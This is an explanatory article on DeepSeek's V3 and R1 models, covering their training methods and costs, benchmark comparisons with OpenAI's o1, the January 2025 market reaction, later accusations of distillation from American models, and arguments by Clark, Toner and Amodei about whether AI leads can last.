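# What DeepSeek's low-cost models revealed about how quickly frontier AI capabilities spread

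## DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and the claim that no lead can last

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It develops large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The company became famous in January 2025 after releasing two models, DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. Both came close to the best American systems on several standard tests, and DeepSeek said V3's training run cost under $6 million. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine a model's answers) and run them on their own machines. The leading American models were closed, so outsiders could use them only through the developer's service. Many people took V3 and R1 as proof that any lead in AI is temporary, a conclusion that is still disputed.

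DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, co-founded the fund in 2015 and used AI in its trading. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) reports that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI models) in 2021, before the United States restricted their export to China. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* traces the company to Fire-Flyer, the fund's deep-learning research branch, whose work Liang turned into a separate firm in 2023. High-Flyer provided all the funding. When ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* introduced a July 2024 interview with Liang, the company had no plans to raise outside money and had already set off a price war among Chinese developers with an earlier model, V2. DeepSeek was therefore new mainly to the Western public in January 2025,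 when it already had a wealthy parent and at least 10,000 advanced chips.

### How DeepSeek trained the two models

V3 is mostly the product of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage in making a language model. The training program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, which saves a great deal of computation.

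Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in single operations (FLOP) or in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to reproduce the calculation. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens, or about 180,000 GPU hours (2,048 × 3.7 × 24). At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million GPU hours, a little under two months on the cluster. Some short later stages brought the total to 2.788 million GPU hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the figure reported in headlines.

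R1 is V3's pretrained base with more training on top, chiefly reinforcement learning, in which the program rewards the model for good answers. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a first version, R1-Zero, that learned from rewards alone. They gave the base model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check. For each problem the model produced sixteen attempts. A fixed rule then scored every attempt, for a correct final answer and for the proper layout, and nobody showed the model what good reasoning looks like. The program compared each attempt with the other fifteen:

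A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the attempt's reward, and A determines how strongly the program pushes the model toward or away from that attempt. Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are correct, with a reward of 1, and twelve are wrong, with a reward of 0 (leaving layout aside). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct attempt gets an A of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally, and such a model comes from expensive pretraining.

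Reinforcement learning worked strikingly well on V3's base model. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew much longer as it learned to write out intermediate steps, check them and start again. But they were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start of training. It later added a round of training on about 800,000 worked examples, mostly written by an intermediate version of the model, followed by more reinforcement learning.

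DeepSeek also used the 800,000 samples for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It distilled R1 into six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, published by the Chinese company Alibaba and the American company Meta respectively. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) rated the two largest as equal to o1-mini, the smaller version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It released the whole set under the very permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed others to train their own models on R1's outputs.

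### R1 against OpenAI's o1

The release note also described R1 itself as "on par with OpenAI-o1", then the best-known model of its kind. Guo and colleagues report scores that partly support this. Comparing R1's scores with those in the V3 column shows how much the later training added.

| Test | What it measures | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics (% correct) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
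| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science questions (% correct) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces | programming contests (rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SimpleQA | short questions of fact (% correct) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 effectively matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, but trailed it somewhat in science and badly in factual knowledge. This is as one would expect from how DeepSeek trained it. Reinforcement learning doubled the score on AIME, where a rule can check the answer, but raised the SimpleQA score by only about five points.

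A table like this can show that two models belong in the same class on a certain kind of problem. It cannot rank them finely. AIME 2024 has thirty problems, so R1's advantage there amounts to less than a fifth of one problem. Nor did DeepSeek test the two models side by side. Its researchers had trouble reaching o1 from mainland China and copied the scores from OpenAI's own reports. There is also the possibility that test questions had found their way into the training text. Guo and colleagues removed passages that shared a run of ten words or so with a test question, but they concede that a paraphrase would slip through and that tests from before 2024 may be affected. GPQA is one of these. (OpenAI's scores may of course suffer from the same problem.)

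Such tests do not measure everything. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, judged in *On DeepSeek's r1* that R1 was "still a notch below o1" in the quality of its output. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, rated it more favorably. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model after the site corrected for style. Perhaps R1 was very close to o1 and slightly worse in ways that depended on the user.

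The table's main limitation for judging leads, however, is that it compares only products on sale in January 2025. OpenAI had a stronger model, o3, on the way, and Mowshowitz placed R1 further behind that one. A developer's lead depends partly on what it has not yet released, which a comparison of released models cannot measure. Newer models have long since surpassed all the scores in the table.

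### The reaction of January 2025

News of R1 stayed mostly within the field for a few days after its release, until its price drew wider attention. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. DeepSeek's free app climbed to the top of Apple's download chart. On Sunday 26 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into space in 1957.

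The next day investors sold technology shares heavily. Nvidia fell 17%, losing roughly $600 billion in market value (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* called it the biggest one-day loss any US company had suffered. The Nasdaq fell by more than 3%, and even Constellation Energy, an electricity company whose shares had risen on demand from data centres, lost a fifth of its value.

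Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*, reported these investors' reasoning that if a good model does not need tens of thousands of the newest chips at full price, the companies that sell and hoard such chips are worth less. That is a forecast about spending on chips, and it implies nothing definite about which developer will have the best model in a year. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, rejected even the forecast and told clients to buy, arguing that a competitive chatbot is a much smaller thing than the infrastructure of the American technology companies. The reporting also conflated V3 and R1. McKenna compared "two months" and "under $6 million" with OpenAI's spending on o1, but both figures belong to V3, and the model that rivalled o1 was R1.

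Hetzner went further than the market did, and wrote that China appeared to have caught up with the United States and might be about to overtake it. The Sputnik comparison encourages this thought but fits poorly, because the Soviet Union launched a satellite when nobody else had one, whereas DeepSeek matched a model that OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more careful. In a Reddit question session, which Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) dates to Friday 31 January, he wrote that OpenAI would produce better models but "we will maintain less of a lead than we did ...", an answer that Vice quoted. His prediction that the lead would shrink is more credible than his prediction that it would survive, which he had an obvious interest in making.

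### From cheap models to proliferation

Some readers of the R1 paper were less concerned with the race between companies than with who would soon be able to use such models. On 27 January, the day of the sell-off, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, ran the headline "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed" in *Import AI 397* (Clark, 2025). He based his argument on the 800,000 samples used for distillation, which had shown that a developer can turn a decent model with no training in long reasoning into a reasoning model with fewer than a million examples. Until then, a government could hope to control such systems through chips, electricity and the websites that serve the models, provided that the written-out reasoning did not leak. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning from users, but once R1 was free to download, anyone could generate as many examples as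 they liked. Clark concluded that these forms of control "have become moot".

The small amount of text involved supports Clark's point about cost. At the average length that Guo and colleagues give, the samples total about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 1/3,400 of the text used to pretrain V3. But Clark himself says the recipe is easy "if you have a good model to start with", and somebody must still pay to pretrain that model. Copying R1's reasoning also only moves a model towards R1's level. To go beyond it, a developer needs further reinforcement learning, for which DeepSeek published the method but could not supply the compute. Clark therefore shows only that the spread of an existing level of ability is guaranteed. This is compatible with the argument that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in the same week, that falling costs do not end a lead.

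Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, reached a similar conclusion later in 2025 without relying on DeepSeek as evidence. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts from the premise that the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it. Often, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a good laptop only a couple of years later. Toner therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A "frontier target" concerns the most advanced systems at the time, whatever they can do, and governments can pursue it by watching a few enormous clusters. A "fixed-capability target" concerns one particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. Pursuing that kind of target resembles controlling a bomb that needs less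 uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and governments have to suspect every landowner.

She advises planning for the spread. She calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", which can be used to secure power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. She favours modest delays to lengthen the buffer but admits that it may still be too short if progress is very fast. She regards controls on chip exports as useless against a person with eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the largest clusters. That second view assumes that a lead at the frontier can be held.

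Liang's remarks show the same division. In a July 2024 interview, he said that the protection a company gets from keeping its technology closed is "temporary", and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He later added that "replication requires time and cost", and named the ban on advanced chips, rather than money, as DeepSeek's real problem. Two years later, he still saw the chip ban as the obstacle. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an account of investor minutes that leaked in July 2026, reports that he expected the United States to keep its advantage in capability for now, while China drives down the price.

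The debate over DeepSeek has tended to treat two claims as one. The weak claim is that any given capability soon becomes cheap and widely held, and the strong claim is that no developer or country can stay ahead. Clark and Toner argue for the weak claim, while people who say China has caught up and is about to pass the United States rely on the strong one.

The weak claim does not imply the strong claim. A follower could match every capability exactly twelve months after the leader and still never catch up. Nor does the strong claim imply the weak one, because two very rich developers could keep overtaking each other while nobody else could afford to match either. Testing the weak claim requires holding a level of performance fixed and tracking how its cost falls and how many developers reach it. To test the strong claim, one has to measure repeatedly the lag between a frontier model first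 reaching a score and another developer matching it, and see whether that lag shrinks towards zero or the order at the top changes. R1 is good evidence for the weak claim because it put a model close to o1 on the open internet. For the strong claim, it provides only one measurement, taken before OpenAI's next model came out.

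## What the models cost to train, and what the published figures leave out

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million is V3's final-run cost, the price of the chip time for the run that produced the released model, at an assumed rental rate. The figure is very probably right for that run. It became controversial because many people took it for the total development cost, which is everything a developer spends to be able to make such a model, including chips, staff, experiments, failed runs and data. Outsiders can check V3's final-run cost fairly well, but they can hardly check its total development cost at all.

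### Why V3 needed so little compute

Most of the saving comes from the mixture of experts. In an ordinary ("dense") language model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. V3 has 58 layers in which most of the parameters belong to 256 small networks, the experts. In each of these layers a router scores the experts for the token at hand, and only the eight with the highest scores do any work, together with one shared expert that handles every token. The arithmetic of training grows with the number of parameters at work. V3 therefore costs about as much per token as a dense model of 37 billion parameters, an eighteenth of what a dense model of 671 billion would need. (A dense model of that size would presumably also be better, so eighteenfold overstates the saving at equal quality.)

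The design can fail if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the chips that hold the others then sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads, but a penalty that is too strong makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score. After every training step, the program lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones.

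DeepSeek also did most of the multiplications on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed and also saves memory. But eight bits cover only a small range of values, so the program has to scale a table of numbers until the largest entry fits. A single unusually large entry then pushes many of the others towards zero. DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affects only its own group. They also moved running totals into a more precise format at short intervals and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. They tested the method on two smaller models, training for about a trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the training error differed from that of a 16-bit version by under 0.25%.

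Even so, the run was not especially efficient. The experts sit on different chips, so the cluster has to send each token's data to eight experts and back in all 58 layers. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that the outward trips alone would have taken more than eleven days over the slower of the cluster's two networks. With the return trips, and similar traffic when the program works out how to adjust the parameters, communication could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. The H800 made this harder because Nvidia, to comply with US export rules, had given it the computing power of the H100 but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers restricted each token to experts on at most four of the cluster's eight-chip machines and scheduled most transfers for moments when the chips were busy computing something else.

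Meta reported using 30.84 million H100 GPU hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a dense open-weight model from July 2024. That is eleven times V3's total, for a similar amount of text. Llama also uses eleven times as many parameters for each token, 405 billion against 37 billion. Because the two ratios nearly match, DeepSeek's chips must have done about as much useful arithmetic per hour as Meta's. The 8-bit numbers and careful scheduling seem to have roughly made up for the communication overhead, and the mixture of experts seems to account for nearly all of the difference in GPU hours.

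V3's other well-known technique, multi-head latent attention, saves money mainly after pretraining. As a language model writes, it stores data about every earlier token, which can fill the chips' memory when the text is long. V3 instead stores a short compressed vector for each token and reconstructs what it needs from that. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the reduction in stored data at about 93%, which lets the same hardware serve many more users. The technique does require extra arithmetic on long texts. Cheaper generation also helped DeepSeek train R1, since much of reinforcement learning consists of having the model write out attempts.

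### Checking the bill

DeepSeek published the chip hours for V3 when it released the model. It disclosed those for R1 only later, in the version of *DeepSeek-R1* that the journal Nature published in September 2025. Together, the two accounts give the following costs.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
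| V3: later tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing worked examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Nobody outside the company can inspect its records, but Epoch AI worked out whether the hours for V3's pretraining are plausible. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to run the model and four to calculate how each parameter should change:

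6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI assumed a version of the H800 that can perform at most 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. In 2.66 million chip-hours, such chips could have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so DeepSeek used roughly 23% of their capacity, which is a mediocre rate. If DeepSeek had concealed some of the hours, the true rate would be even lower, so Epoch AI thought the real mystery was why the run had cost so much.

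Some sceptics had argued that V3 was too good to have been trained with only 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's smaller Llama 3 70B took about twice as many and did markedly worse on tests. Epoch AI replied that Llama lacked most of V3's design improvements, and that DeepSeek may also have had better data. The point about design is convincing, because anyone can download V3 and count its parameters. Only DeepSeek knows how much text it used, although the reported 14.8 trillion tokens is normal for a model of this size. DeepSeek also did not pay the assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, since it mostly runs its own data centres. At $3 per GPU-hour, V3 would have cost $8.4 million to train, and the press coverage would have been much the same.

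Epoch AI guessed in early 2025 that training R1 had cost about $1 million on top of V3's pretraining. DeepSeek later put the figure at $294,000. The two figures are reasonably close, but partly by luck. Epoch AI assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 problems and 64 attempts per problem, or about 520 million attempts in total. DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero implies about 5 million (10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem). R1-Zero's run therefore used about a hundredth of the attempts Epoch AI had assumed but cost about a fifth as much as its estimate, which means each attempt took some twenty times as much chip time as Epoch AI had allowed. Longer answers probably explain part of this difference, and inefficient use of the chips probably explains the rest.

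Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek initially withheld a training figure for R1 because it would have revealed more chips than the company wished to admit. The published account mentions only 512 H800s, running for 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 on R1. If this account is accurate, the suspicion was wrong, at least about these runs. But DeepSeek also says that its researchers experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips before the full-size run, and the published costs don't include that work.

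### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek never presented the figure as its total spending. The V3 report says immediately afterward that the figure excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers remove or alter one component to see what it contributes. The excluded work presumably includes the trials of 8-bit training and the invention of multi-head latent attention, which according to Patel and colleagues occupied a whole team for several months. DeepSeek also tuned V3 partly on reasoning examples from an internal model of the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours for V3's tuning can hardly include the training of that model.

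Patel and colleagues compared treating the $6 million as the full cost to mistaking one item on a bill of materials for the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. About 10,000 of these were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s. The rest were apparently H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. Patel and colleagues put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

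These estimates do not contradict DeepSeek's figure, because they cover servers that last for years and that DeepSeek and High-Flyer share for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training. If 50,000 chips ran all year, they would provide 438 million GPU hours, of which V3's training run would take 0.6%. The total cost of developing V3 lies somewhere between DeepSeek's $5.6 million and the $1.6 billion estimated for the servers, but nobody outside the company can say where.

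The SemiAnalysis estimate rests on much weaker public evidence than the figure it was meant to correct. Anyone can repeat Epoch AI's calculation, whereas Patel and colleagues state what they "believe" about the number of chips and refer readers to a proprietary model for the details. Their general point, that a lab needs far more money than it spends on training one model, would still hold if they were wrong by a factor of two or three. They say Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model Amodei had used for his own comparison two days earlier, cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and Anthropic still had to raise billions.

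The relevant figure depends on who wants to build the model. A company that already has the chips, the engineers and a tested training recipe could repeat V3's training run for about $6 million. A newcomer would need to spend far more than that, but less than DeepSeek spent, because DeepSeek published much of its recipe.

### R1's price

R1's price also caused confusion about its training cost. R1's output sold for about $2.20 per million tokens and o1's for $60, but this 27-fold gap does not show how much less R1 cost to train. A price per token is meant to cover the cost of running a model, which is separate from the cost of training it, and a seller can set the price well above or below either. DeepSeek itself was selling V3's output at a temporary discount, for $0.30 per million tokens instead of $1.10, although the model cost as much to run as before.

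Epoch AI attributed most of the price difference between R1 and o1 to OpenAI's large profit margins and DeepSeek's very thin ones, but didn't rule out that R1 was also somewhat more efficient. Patel and colleagues likewise thought that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They pointed out that Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and at a lower price, and that hardly anyone had noticed. Neither group had access to the companies' accounts, and OpenAI has not disclosed o1's size, so the split between margin and efficiency remains a guess. In either case, customers could now buy answers of roughly o1's quality for a small fraction of what OpenAI charged.

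### Distillation as an unpaid input

DeepSeek may also have trained V3 and R1 on answers from American models, which the American companies' terms of use forbid. If it did, its competitors paid for some of the work that went into V3 and R1, and the published figures leave out that expense.

Patel and colleagues already thought in January 2025 that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI addressed the subject in a memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, dated 12 February 2026 according to Fox News. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs. Anthropic made a similar accusation that month against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude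 through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, according to Lawfare. In April, the White House issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, called the $5.6 million figure "misleading" in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, saying it omitted the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also follow, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. None of the six companies named in the advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment (*US intelligence advisory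 names six Chinese AI firms*).

A year earlier, DeepSeek's researchers had denied, in correspondence with the referees that Nature published beside the R1 paper, that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The paper describes V3's pretraining text as ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but concedes that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. The researchers also write that they did not intentionally add such answers in the last phase of pretraining. These statements about pretraining do not show where DeepSeek got all the examples it later used to tune V3.

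The public evidence against DeepSeek consists mostly of counts of accounts and exchanges, which cannot show how much any model gained from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the Chinese industry. The agencies' advisory is also weak evidence about the original V3 and R1. It lists twelve American models from which DeepSeek supposedly drew training data for the pair, but at least eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1. Those eight could only have contributed to the updated versions that DeepSeek later released under the same names. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, are old enough to have contributed to the originals.

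Distillation also could not have reduced the chip hours DeepSeek reported, because a run over 14.8 trillion tokens takes the same arithmetic whoever wrote the text. At most, borrowed answers made the model better for the same money, probably in the later tuning, where a small amount of text has a large effect. Paying for those answers would not have added much to the bill. At o1's full list price, the 4.3 billion tokens of worked examples used for R1 would have cost roughly $260,000. The research that produced a model worth copying was the larger expense, and token list prices do not reflect it.

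R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rewards alone, is the best evidence that DeepSeek did not simply copy other companies' models. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning, although The Next Web reports that some distillers got around this kind of protection by asking a model to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer it had just given. Just Security concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may well be true of the whole period up to 2026, but engineering alone is enough to explain the $5.576 million cost of V3's training run. How much of V3's quality came from other companies' models is unknown.

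If the accusers are right that distillation is central to how Chinese companies build models, a low final-run cost partly measures how cheaply a company can follow a leader. The follower needs the leader to build the better model first, and it cannot overtake by copying alone. The leader can also try to stop the copying. The security agencies recommend that American companies subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers, though The Next Web objects that this risks giving innocent customers worse answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

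Heavy reliance on distillation would thus support the weak claim, that any given capability soon becomes cheap and widely held, but count against the strong claim, that no developer can stay ahead. It would still hurt the leader, which may keep its lead but find it much harder to finance after paying for the research and then competing on price with companies that copied the results.

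## Amodei's case that falling costs do not end a lead

Falling costs help the leading company as well as the companies behind it. Pilz, Heim and Brown worked out the consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), about a year before DeepSeek released V3. Amodei made much the same argument in January 2025, adding figures from inside the industry and a conclusion about chips.

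### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues start from a simple relation:

p = f(i)

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, and p is the model's performance on some direct measure, such as how accurately it predicts text. The function f rises over time because chips deliver more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Together, these changes cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

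As f rises, a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). Every developer, including the richest, can also get a better model each year for the same budget (the performance effect).

Suppose the cost of any given level falls fourfold a year, and a follower has 1/k of the leader's budget. The follower can afford the leader's present level once its cost has fallen by a factor of k, which takes

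t = ln k / ln 4 years

A follower with half the leader's budget needs 6 months to match the leader's current model. With a quarter of the budget it needs 12 months, and with a tenth about 20. By then, the leader can spend the same budget on a model that would have cost k times as much at the start, where k is the ratio of the leader's budget to the follower's, so the follower is still the same number of months behind. The weak claim is true because every capability spreads, but the strong claim is false because the order never changes.

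Under this formula, the faster costs fall, the less time a leader stays ahead, even if its budget advantage doesn't change. A follower with a quarter of the leader's budget trails by 32 months if costs fall by a factor of 1.68 a year, but by only 12 months if they fall by a factor of 4. The shorter lead matters a good deal to a company that has to earn back its training costs before cheaper equivalents arrive.

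All this assumes that the ratio of budgets stays constant. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest investors doubled their spending on training compute every two years. If a follower with a quarter of the leader's budget kept its budget flat for those two years, k would rise to 8 and the lag to 18 months. If it raised enough money to match the leader's budget, the lag would disappear.

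The formula also assumes that everyone shares efficiency gains, but leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret. A private method that halves the leader's costs doubles k, which adds another six months to the lead. DeepSeek, by contrast, published V3's methods, so American companies with larger clusters could adopt them too.

The formula also does not account for developers using models they did not train. Once DeepSeek put R1's parameters online, anyone able to run R1 could reach its level with no lag, whatever their budget. Distillation and theft have a similar effect.

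Finally, a lead lasts only if performance has room to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. A richer developer can hardly do better, so followers catch up permanently on such tasks.

### Amodei's version of the argument

Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, illustrates the value of scale with hypothetical figures: a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, most of which save little, though some halve the cost and a few cut it tenfold. He guesses that together they reduce the cost of a given level of capability about fourfold a year. He argues that companies spend the savings on building better models because a more capable model is worth so much.

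On Amodei's illustrative curve, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points to a model's test score, so a year's fourfold gain in efficiency adds about 12. In that year, a company spending $100 million goes from 60% to 72%, and one spending $10 million goes from 40% to 52%. After 20 months the smaller company reaches 60%, but the larger one is at 80%. The gap closes only when the leader approaches 100% and the test has no harder tasks, so scores on a nearly solved test will converge even if the developers' abilities do not.

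The essay attributes R1 to a third process, the arrival of a new stage of training. Developers were spending so little on reinforcement learning for reasoning that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore produce a good reasoning model cheaply if they already had a strong pretrained model. Amodei considered V3 the real innovation and R1 essentially a replication of o1. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 for R1's additional training closely fits this account. He expected the opportunity to disappear quickly as companies raised their spending on this stage to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

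### Was V3 "on-trend at best"?

Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's". If training costs fall fourfold a year, as he estimated, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost about a quarter as much by the end of 2024. He judged V3 to be enough worse than Sonnet to halve the expected cost again, so about an eighth of Sonnet's cost would have been normal. He concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best".

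The table tests this using an illustrative cost of $30 million for Sonnet, a one-year gap, and Amodei's factor of two for quality. The slowest rate, 1.68x, comes from a 2020 paper by his team and covers only algorithms. The middle rate combines that with a doubling of GPU performance per dollar every two years, as reported by Pilz and colleagues.

| Assumed fall in cost per year | Predicted cost of V3 | V3's reported $5.6 million |
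|---|---|---|
| 4x | $3.8 million | 49% above the trend |
| 2.4x | $6.3 million | 12% below the trend |
| 1.68x | $8.9 million | 38% below the trend |

On these figures, Amodei is right if costs were falling by more than about 2.7x a year, so he is right at the fourfold rate and wrong at the older one. He says that progress has probably sped up a lot since 2020, which is plausible, but he calls 4x a guess. In support, he points out that Sonnet's price was a tenth of the original GPT-4's fifteen months earlier. That would be a fall of more than sixfold a year, but in prices, not training costs.

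The comparison also depends on Sonnet's cost and on how V3's quality compared with Sonnet's. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was slightly cheaper than even the 4x trend predicts. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the 4x trend predicts a cost of $7.5 million, and V3 again cost less. Only Anthropic knows Sonnet's cost, and the allowance for quality is Amodei's own judgement, which he called generous to DeepSeek.

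DeepSeek looks better in a comparison that outsiders can check. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, use V3's elevenfold saving in GPU hours over Llama 3.1 405B as a rough measure of its gain in efficiency. Llama was only five months older, and a trend of 4x a year predicts less than a twofold saving over that time. But Meta had chosen an ordinary dense design, so Llama may be a poor measure of what the best closed developers could do. V3 may have been fairly ordinary by their standards, even if it was a large advance on other published models.

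Amodei has an obvious commercial interest. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and gains if investors think V3 unremarkable and if the US government keeps chips from Chinese rivals. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), reprinted from the Global Times, makes this charge bluntly, though Chinese state media have their own interest. Anthropic's position has also lost it some customers. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, said that it refuses service to firms majority-owned from restricted regions such as China, wherever those firms are based. Amodei's interest is a good reason to be wary of figures that only Anthropic can check. It matters less for the general argument about leads, which Pilz and colleagues had already made without those figures.

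### From costs to chips

If a lead depends on relative resources, a government can preserve it by limiting a rival's resources. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. Several American companies would have the chips. If China could get them too, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and capital into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time.

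Amodei argued that DeepSeek's chips did not show that the export controls had failed, because the controls were not designed to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He valued the 50,000 chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. A million chips at that price would cost $20 billion, and he thought trade on that scale would be very hard to hide. Many of DeepSeek's chips were also legal when it acquired them. The US government did not ban the H800 until October 2023, and Amodei wanted it to ban the H20 as well.

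Amodei thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can help build better AI systems. In the formula, the leader's efficiency would then rise faster than the follower's. If the leader's efficiency improved sixfold a year and the follower's fourfold, the lag would grow by three and a half months every year. He presented this only as a possibility. A durable lead would require the leader to keep the gains to itself, and followers can also use AI in their own research.

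Sanderson and colleagues object that limits on hardware do not stop progress in algorithms. They trained small language models of two sizes with and without various algorithmic improvements. Some improvements helped at both sizes, and together they had the effect of up to 3.5 times as much compute. A country cut off from new chips could keep making such gains. The other improvements harmed the smaller models and made little difference to the larger ones. The researchers expect these to help only at much greater scale, and they include the transformer (the design behind current language models) and the mixture of experts that DeepSeek used. The experiments used tiny models, so they are weak evidence about the frontier. But if the pattern holds, restricted developers will keep improving while missing some of the largest gains, which is roughly what Amodei would want.

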